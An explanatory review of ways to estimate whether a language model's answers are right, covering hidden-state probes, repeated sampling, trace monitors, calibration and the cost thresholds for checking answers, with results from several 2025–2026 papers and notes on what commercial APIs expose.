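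Zhou and colleagues propose a probe that averages hidden states over tokens chosen by their uncertainty. On TruthfulQA, its AUROC was 0.73 to 0.76, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for the average log probability. On trivia, its AUROC was at most 0.012 higher than the log probability's, and for one model it was slightly lower. The paper also reports AUROCs on mathematics, but not on the answers that false passages had made wrong. The probe may help with ordinary errors, but these results don't show whether it can detect errors caused by false passages.

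### Truth probes on realistic statements

Some researchers train general-purpose probes to separate true statements from false ones, but a probe that works on artificial statements may fail on a model's own answers. Early tests often used sentences such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", which a model is unlikely to write. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) repeated one such study, then made the statements more realistic.

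The second test kept the sentence templates but used false statements to which the model assigned about the same probability as the true ones. The third test used the model's own right and wrong answers to trivia questions, each of which it answered ten times. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Statements | Llama 2 7B | OPT 6.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Templates with random falsehoods | 83% | 71% |
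| Templates with plausible falsehoods | 77% | 65% |
| The model's own trivia answers | 59% | 58% |

The third test was also harder because Servedio and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly about half the time. Each question had similar numbers of right and wrong answers, so a probe could gain little from recognising difficult questions. The result shows how poorly these probes distinguished true answers from false ones. It doesn't measure how well probes detect confident errors, because the model's errors varied between samples and semantic entropy could have flagged many of the questions as risky.

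Both models are old, and the result may not hold for every kind of question. Gekhman and colleagues' probes were much better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but they were trained and tested on the same four kinds of factual question.

### Signals of uncertainty and signals of truth

A signal of uncertainty reflects how strongly the model favours an answer, or whether it has relevant information to recall. A signal of truth would have to differ between a right answer and a wrong one that the model favours equally. A well-trained model is usually right when it strongly favours an answer, so measures of uncertainty can have a good AUROC overall and still miss the confident errors.

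A correct answer can become wrong when a fact changes after the model is trained. Qwen2.5-7B, given no passage to read, named Joe Biden as the US president, which was right when Alibaba trained the model but became wrong in January 2025. The same model with the same prompt computes the same token probabilities and hidden states on both dates, so a score based only on those numbers can't fall when the answer becomes wrong.

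Other confident errors do show up in the model's internal states, especially when something goes wrong during the computation. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that hidden states clearly indicated when a model was working from corrupted input, even though its stated confidence mostly reflected whether the output looked plausible. A probe can help detect such errors because the computation differs from the normal case.

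Rewording the question can also expose some errors. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested two open models on factual questions, using about ten rewordings of each question and several instructions and sampling settings. Of the questions the models first got wrong, they answered 62% correctly in at least one variation. On another 36%, they never answered correctly or expressed doubt. When one of the instructions invited the models to say "I don't know", that 36% fell to 4%, because the models expressed doubt at least once on most of these questions.

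On average, seven methods based on uncertainty missed half of the remaining 4%, compared with 36% of the errors that a variation could correct. The methods differed widely, and those that use hidden states did best. Kim and colleagues call these persistent errors confabulations, although Farquhar and colleagues use that word for errors that change from one sample to the next.

The table lists errors for which the model's own signals may give no warning, and the outside evidence that could expose them.

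| Cause of the error | Evidence that could expose it |
|---|---|
| The fact has changed since training | A current source |
| The training text repeated a mistake | A reliable source that doesn't repeat it |
| The model confused a related fact with the one requested | A source that states the requested fact |
| The prompt contains a false passage | A source independent of that passage |

A second model can provide some of this evidence, because models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made consistent errors. Tan and colleagues had a second model read the first one's answers and trained a probe on the second model's hidden states. The AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B's consistent errors on science questions was 0.83 with that model's own hidden states and 0.88 when they added those of Llama 3.1 70B. Most of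 that gain came from the larger model, since a probe on its hidden states alone reached 0.87. Adding the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B instead raised the AUROC to 0.85. But two models trained on similar text can share a misconception, and neither will have learned about events after its training.

Outside information helps only if it contains the missing fact. In Kim and colleagues' tests, methods that used outside information corrected about 20% of the persistent errors they detected, while other methods corrected almost none.

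## Which measures should inform a decision about a given answer?

A confidence score is useful only if it can change what someone does with the answer. Suppose that acting on a wrong answer costs 10 and that having a person check an answer costs 1. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, using it unchecked has an expected cost of $10(1-p)$, which is less than 1 only when $p$ is above 0.9. With a cost $L$ for an error and $c$ for a check, it pays to release the answer unchecked when

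$$p > 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

This assumes that the check always finds and corrects the error. If it catches only a share $d$ of errors, the threshold becomes $1 - c/(dL)$. With a checker who catches 80% of errors, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.875, because a weaker check is worth doing less often.

Suppose releasing a wrong answer costs 10, checking an answer costs 1, and a model gives an answer a confidence of 0.95. If the model is calibrated, releasing the answer unchecked has an expected cost of 0.5, so a check would waste money. If only 80% of the answers with this score are right, the expected cost is 2 and checking is cheaper. Over 1,000 such answers, a user who trusted the score would expect to lose 500 but would lose about 2,000, while checking them all would have cost 1,000.

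### Setting the threshold with local answers

To avoid this, the user can mark a sample of answers from their own work as right or wrong, measure how often answers with each score are right, and set the threshold where that frequency reaches 0.9. Published calibration figures are a poor substitute, because calibration depends on the questions. In *When Words Fall Short* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a classifier trained on HotpotQA had an ECE of 0.087 on that dataset and an average of 0.184 on six others.

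The sample does not have to be very large. If 80 out of 100 answers scored around 0.95 are right, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 72% to 88%, which is enough to rule out 90%. If 20 out of 25 are right, the interval runs from about 64% to 96%, which does not rule out 90%.

The sample has to include answers that would normally go unchecked, because checking only the low-scoring answers doesn't show how often the high-scoring ones are wrong. A new model or a new kind of question requires a new sample.

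### Trading coverage for accuracy

Selective answering means releasing only answers that score above a threshold, and coverage is the share released. The table shows an invented set of 1,000 answers with four different scores. The last three columns show the result of releasing all answers down to each row and paying to check the rest.

| Score | Answers | Wrong | Coverage | Accuracy of released answers | Total cost |
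|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 8 | 40% | 98.0% | 680 |
| 0.85 | 300 | 24 | 70% | 95.4% | 620 |
| 0.70 | 200 | 50 | 90% | 90.9% | 920 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 60 | 100% | 85.8% | 1,420 |

Releasing only the top two groups costs the least. Releasing the third as well would still leave 90.9% of the released answers correct, but its 200 answers contain 50 errors, which would cost 500, while checking all 200 would cost 200. The threshold of 0.9 therefore applies to each group of answers with similar scores, not to the average accuracy of all released answers.

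Underconfidence also costs money. Answers scored 0.85 are right 92% of the time here, so a user who treated 0.85 as the probability of being right would check all 300 and pay 60 more than necessary.

Checking every answer would cost 1,000, so the score saves 380. A score like System A's, which is the same for every answer, saves nothing even if perfectly calibrated, because it leaves only the choice between checking everything and releasing everything.

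### What commercial providers return

Hidden states are available only to a model's developer, or to anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, users can request token probabilities only with reasoning turned off. They can turn it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason and so never return token probabilities. The temperature setting is also available only with reasoning off, so a user who samples a model repeatedly with reasoning on can't control how much the answers vary.

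Google made token probabilities generally available on its Vertex AI service in June 2025, according to *Vertex AI Gemini logprobs support*, a feature request by the developer rodrigomalara. The request's example uses Gemini 2.0, so support in current models needs testing. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide to Claude's reasoning, mentions no option for token probabilities.

For their hosted models, all three companies give developers a summary of the reasoning instead of the full trace:

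- **OpenAI** does not expose the raw reasoning but offers a summary on request, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from the time of GPT-5.5. Its open-weight gpt-oss models do return the raw text, as OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains.
- **Anthropic** has no setting that returns the raw reasoning. A different model writes the summary, and current Claude models leave it out unless the developer asks for it. Several of them may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer.
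- **Google** returns abbreviated summaries for Gemini 2.5 and later, according to Google Cloud's *Thinking*.

Such a summary may leave out the false step in the trace, so a monitor that reads it may miss the error. The user can instead ask for a full worked solution as the answer, which is the kind of text that Yeadon and colleagues' monitors read. The length of the trace is easier to get than its text because OpenAI and Google report the number of reasoning tokens. That number alone predicts correctness for some models.

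Most users of the strongest commercial models therefore depend on stated confidence, repeated sampling and a second model that reads the answer. Stated confidence can be a very weak measure of whether an answer is right. Xu and colleagues tested it for three smaller models on HotpotQA and measured an AUROC of 0.51 for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.60 for GPT-5 mini and 0.67 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

### The methods side by side

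The labels in this table are those needed to build the score. Every method also needs some marked answers to set a threshold.

| Method | Access | Labels | Extra computation | When the score arrives | Location or reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | None | A few tokens | With the answer | No |
| Token probabilities of the answer | Token probabilities | None | Almost none | With the answer | Marks unlikely words |
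| Repeated sampling | Text | None | Often 5–10 more answers, plus comparisons | After the extra answers | Shows rival answers |
| Token confidence along the trace | Token probabilities of the trace | None | Almost none per trace | During the reasoning | Marks a low-confidence stretch |
| Monitor that reads the text | Trace or worked solution | None with a prompt, labelled steps if trained | A second model reads the text | During or after | Names a step and a reason, either of which may be wrong |
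| Probe | Hidden states | Marked answers, often 1,000 or more | Almost none | Before, during or after | Only if trained on steps |
| Attribution graph | Parameters and trained transcoders | Labelled steps | One graph per step | After each step | Flags a step, and an expert can study the features |

Wang and Zhang rate the computation needed for stated confidence as low to medium, and for most sampling methods as medium. Methods in which several agents discuss the answer can need even more.

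### Training the reasoning to be easier to judge

Two papers from September 2026 combine signals from both sides of this table. Xu and colleagues use a second full-size language model, the estimator, which reads the question and the whole response and turns its own last hidden state into a score. They first train it on marked responses. Then they hold it fixed and train the answering model with the reward

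$$R = R_{\text{format}} + y - (s - y)^2$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ rewards the required layout, $y$ is again the outcome, and $s$ is the estimator's score. This is Damani and colleagues' reward with the estimator's score in place of the stated confidence. The answering model now earns more when its reasoning makes it easier for the estimator to tell whether the answer is right. The researchers then hold the answering model fixed and train the estimator on fresh responses. They call the method IPoET. One such cycle gave most of the gain, and another added almost nothing.

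The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B after training on HotpotQA.

| | HotpotQA, AUROC | HotpotQA, ECE | Six other sets, AUROC | Six other sets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer tokens | 0.661 | 0.360 | 0.548 | 0.327 |
| Stated confidence, trained with Damani and colleagues' reward | 0.596 | 0.100 | 0.646 | 0.171 |
| Estimator alone | 0.757 | 0.087 | 0.724 | 0.184 |
| IPoET | 0.800 | 0.107 | 0.738 | 0.146 |

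Most of the improvement over stated confidence comes from the estimator alone. The extra cycle raised the AUROC by another 0.043 on HotpotQA, and by 0.016 in a separate experiment on mathematics. For Llama 3.1 8B, the extra cycle raised the AUROC by 0.009 on HotpotQA and lowered it by 0.009 on the other sets. A simpler combination, in which the estimator read responses that already included a stated confidence, did not help. Its AUROC was 0.753, compared with 0.757 without the stated confidence.

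Xu and colleagues conclude that hidden states contain richer confidence signals than the model puts into words. But the hidden states they used belong to the estimator, a second model that sees only the text of the response. A simpler explanation fits the result equally well: the estimator, trained on thousands of graded answers, judges a solution better than the first model rates itself.

Training the estimator took about 15 hours on eight high-end GPUs, and it takes up as much memory as the answering model. It adds little time per answer. Answering and scoring 1,000 questions took 500 seconds, compared with 555 for the model that writes out its own confidence. However, training for too long can make the estimator's scores less accurate. On the other question sets, its Brier score (lower is better) rose from 0.184 to 0.258 as training went on. That is worse than the score of about 0.235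 from giving every answer the same confidence of 0.62, the average accuracy. Developers therefore need to set aside some of the marked answers to tell when to stop training.

### Adding a judge's verdict on the steps

Yu, Xu and colleagues (*ChainUQ*, 2026) start with a probe on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B, mainly those at the tokens of the final conclusion. Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, then marks each reasoning step as consistent or not, without seeing the reference answer. A small classifier combines the probe's score with these marks, token probabilities and other features.

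In one example, Llama was asked whom fellowship holders should be able to lead or guide, and it answered "leadership". The probe scored this answer 0.65. The judge rejected two of the four steps, and the combined score fell to 0.10.

On HotpotQA, ChainUQ had an AUROC of 0.759, compared with 0.749 for the best competing probe. The paper reports an average relative gain of 3.1% across four question sets, which matches the average gain over one competitor, UHead. The average gain over the best competitor on each set is 1.8%.

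Even this gain probably doesn't come from the judge, because the AUROCs seem to be for the probe alone. The score behind them correctly predicted whether an answer was right in 77.9% of cases on HotpotQA. The combined score made correct predictions for 95.9% of the nine-tenths of answers it was most decisive about, and so for at least 86% of all answers, which is too high for the two to be the same score.

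The Brier score is a better measure of what the combination adds. The table compares the probe's score after ordinary rescaling with the combined score.

| | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | StrategyQA | bAbI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, rescaled | 0.157 | 0.224 | 0.111 | 0.197 |
| Combined | 0.049 | 0.159 | 0.109 | 0.148 |

The gains are large on three of the four sets. On those three, the same judge model also used the reference answers to decide which final answers were right. On StrategyQA, where final answers were checked by exact comparison with the reference, the gain almost disappeared. The judge may therefore make the same mistakes in both roles, which would inflate the result. But a lack of data could also explain the difference, because StrategyQA provided only 160 marked answers for fitting the combination, compared with 3,702 for HotpotQA. Yu and colleagues don't report how well the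 judge's marks predict correctness without the probe, so the probe may contribute little to the combined score.

ChainUQ also reports a 4.1% error rate on HotpotQA after setting aside the least certain tenth of cases. This is how often the score wrongly predicts whether an answer is right, not how often released answers are wrong. For example, a wrong answer with a score of 0.02 stays in the group and counts as a success, because the score correctly predicted the error. The paper's ECE, which fell from 0.020 to 0.011 on HotpotQA, follows the same convention.

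ChainUQ requires the model's hidden states, a judge that reads every response, and answers marked right or wrong for each new kind of question. The reported timings of a few thousandths of a second per answer use stored judge results, so they leave out the slowest step, which is running the judge.

### When a second signal is worth paying for

Two signals are better than one when their errors differ. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are right, which is odds of 4 to 1. A signal that is twice as likely to appear when an answer is right as when it is wrong raises the odds to 8 to 1, or 89%, just below the 90% threshold for releasing the answer. If a second signal of the same strength is independent of the first among both right and wrong answers, it raises the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%, and the user can release the answer. If the second signal only repeats the first, the chance stays at 89%, and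 a user who counts both will release answers that needed a check.

Simple ways of combining signals ignore this overlap. BSDetector, one of the methods that Wang and Zhang compared, needs only text and gives a fixed weight of 0.7 to agreement with sampled answers and 0.3 to the model's verdict on its own answer. A classifier trained on answers marked right or wrong can learn how much two signals overlap. Sometimes the second signal adds nothing, as when token confidence was added to trace length in Mallappa's tests. Wang and Zhang warn that discussion between agents with similar biases may use more computation without improving the estimate.

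If the model's information is out of date, all the signals taken from the model can be wrong together, so looking up a current source is more useful than checking more of those signals.

A second measure also has to save more than it costs. In the invented example, checking all 200 answers scored 0.70 costs 200. Suppose a second measure splits them into 120 answers with 5 errors and 80 answers with 45 errors. Releasing the 120 costs 50 and checking the 80 costs 80, which saves 70. If the measure costs 0.05 per answer, using it on this group costs 10. Using it on all 1,000 answers would cost 50, and the extra 40 would be worthwhile only if the decisions it changed in the other groups saved more than 40.
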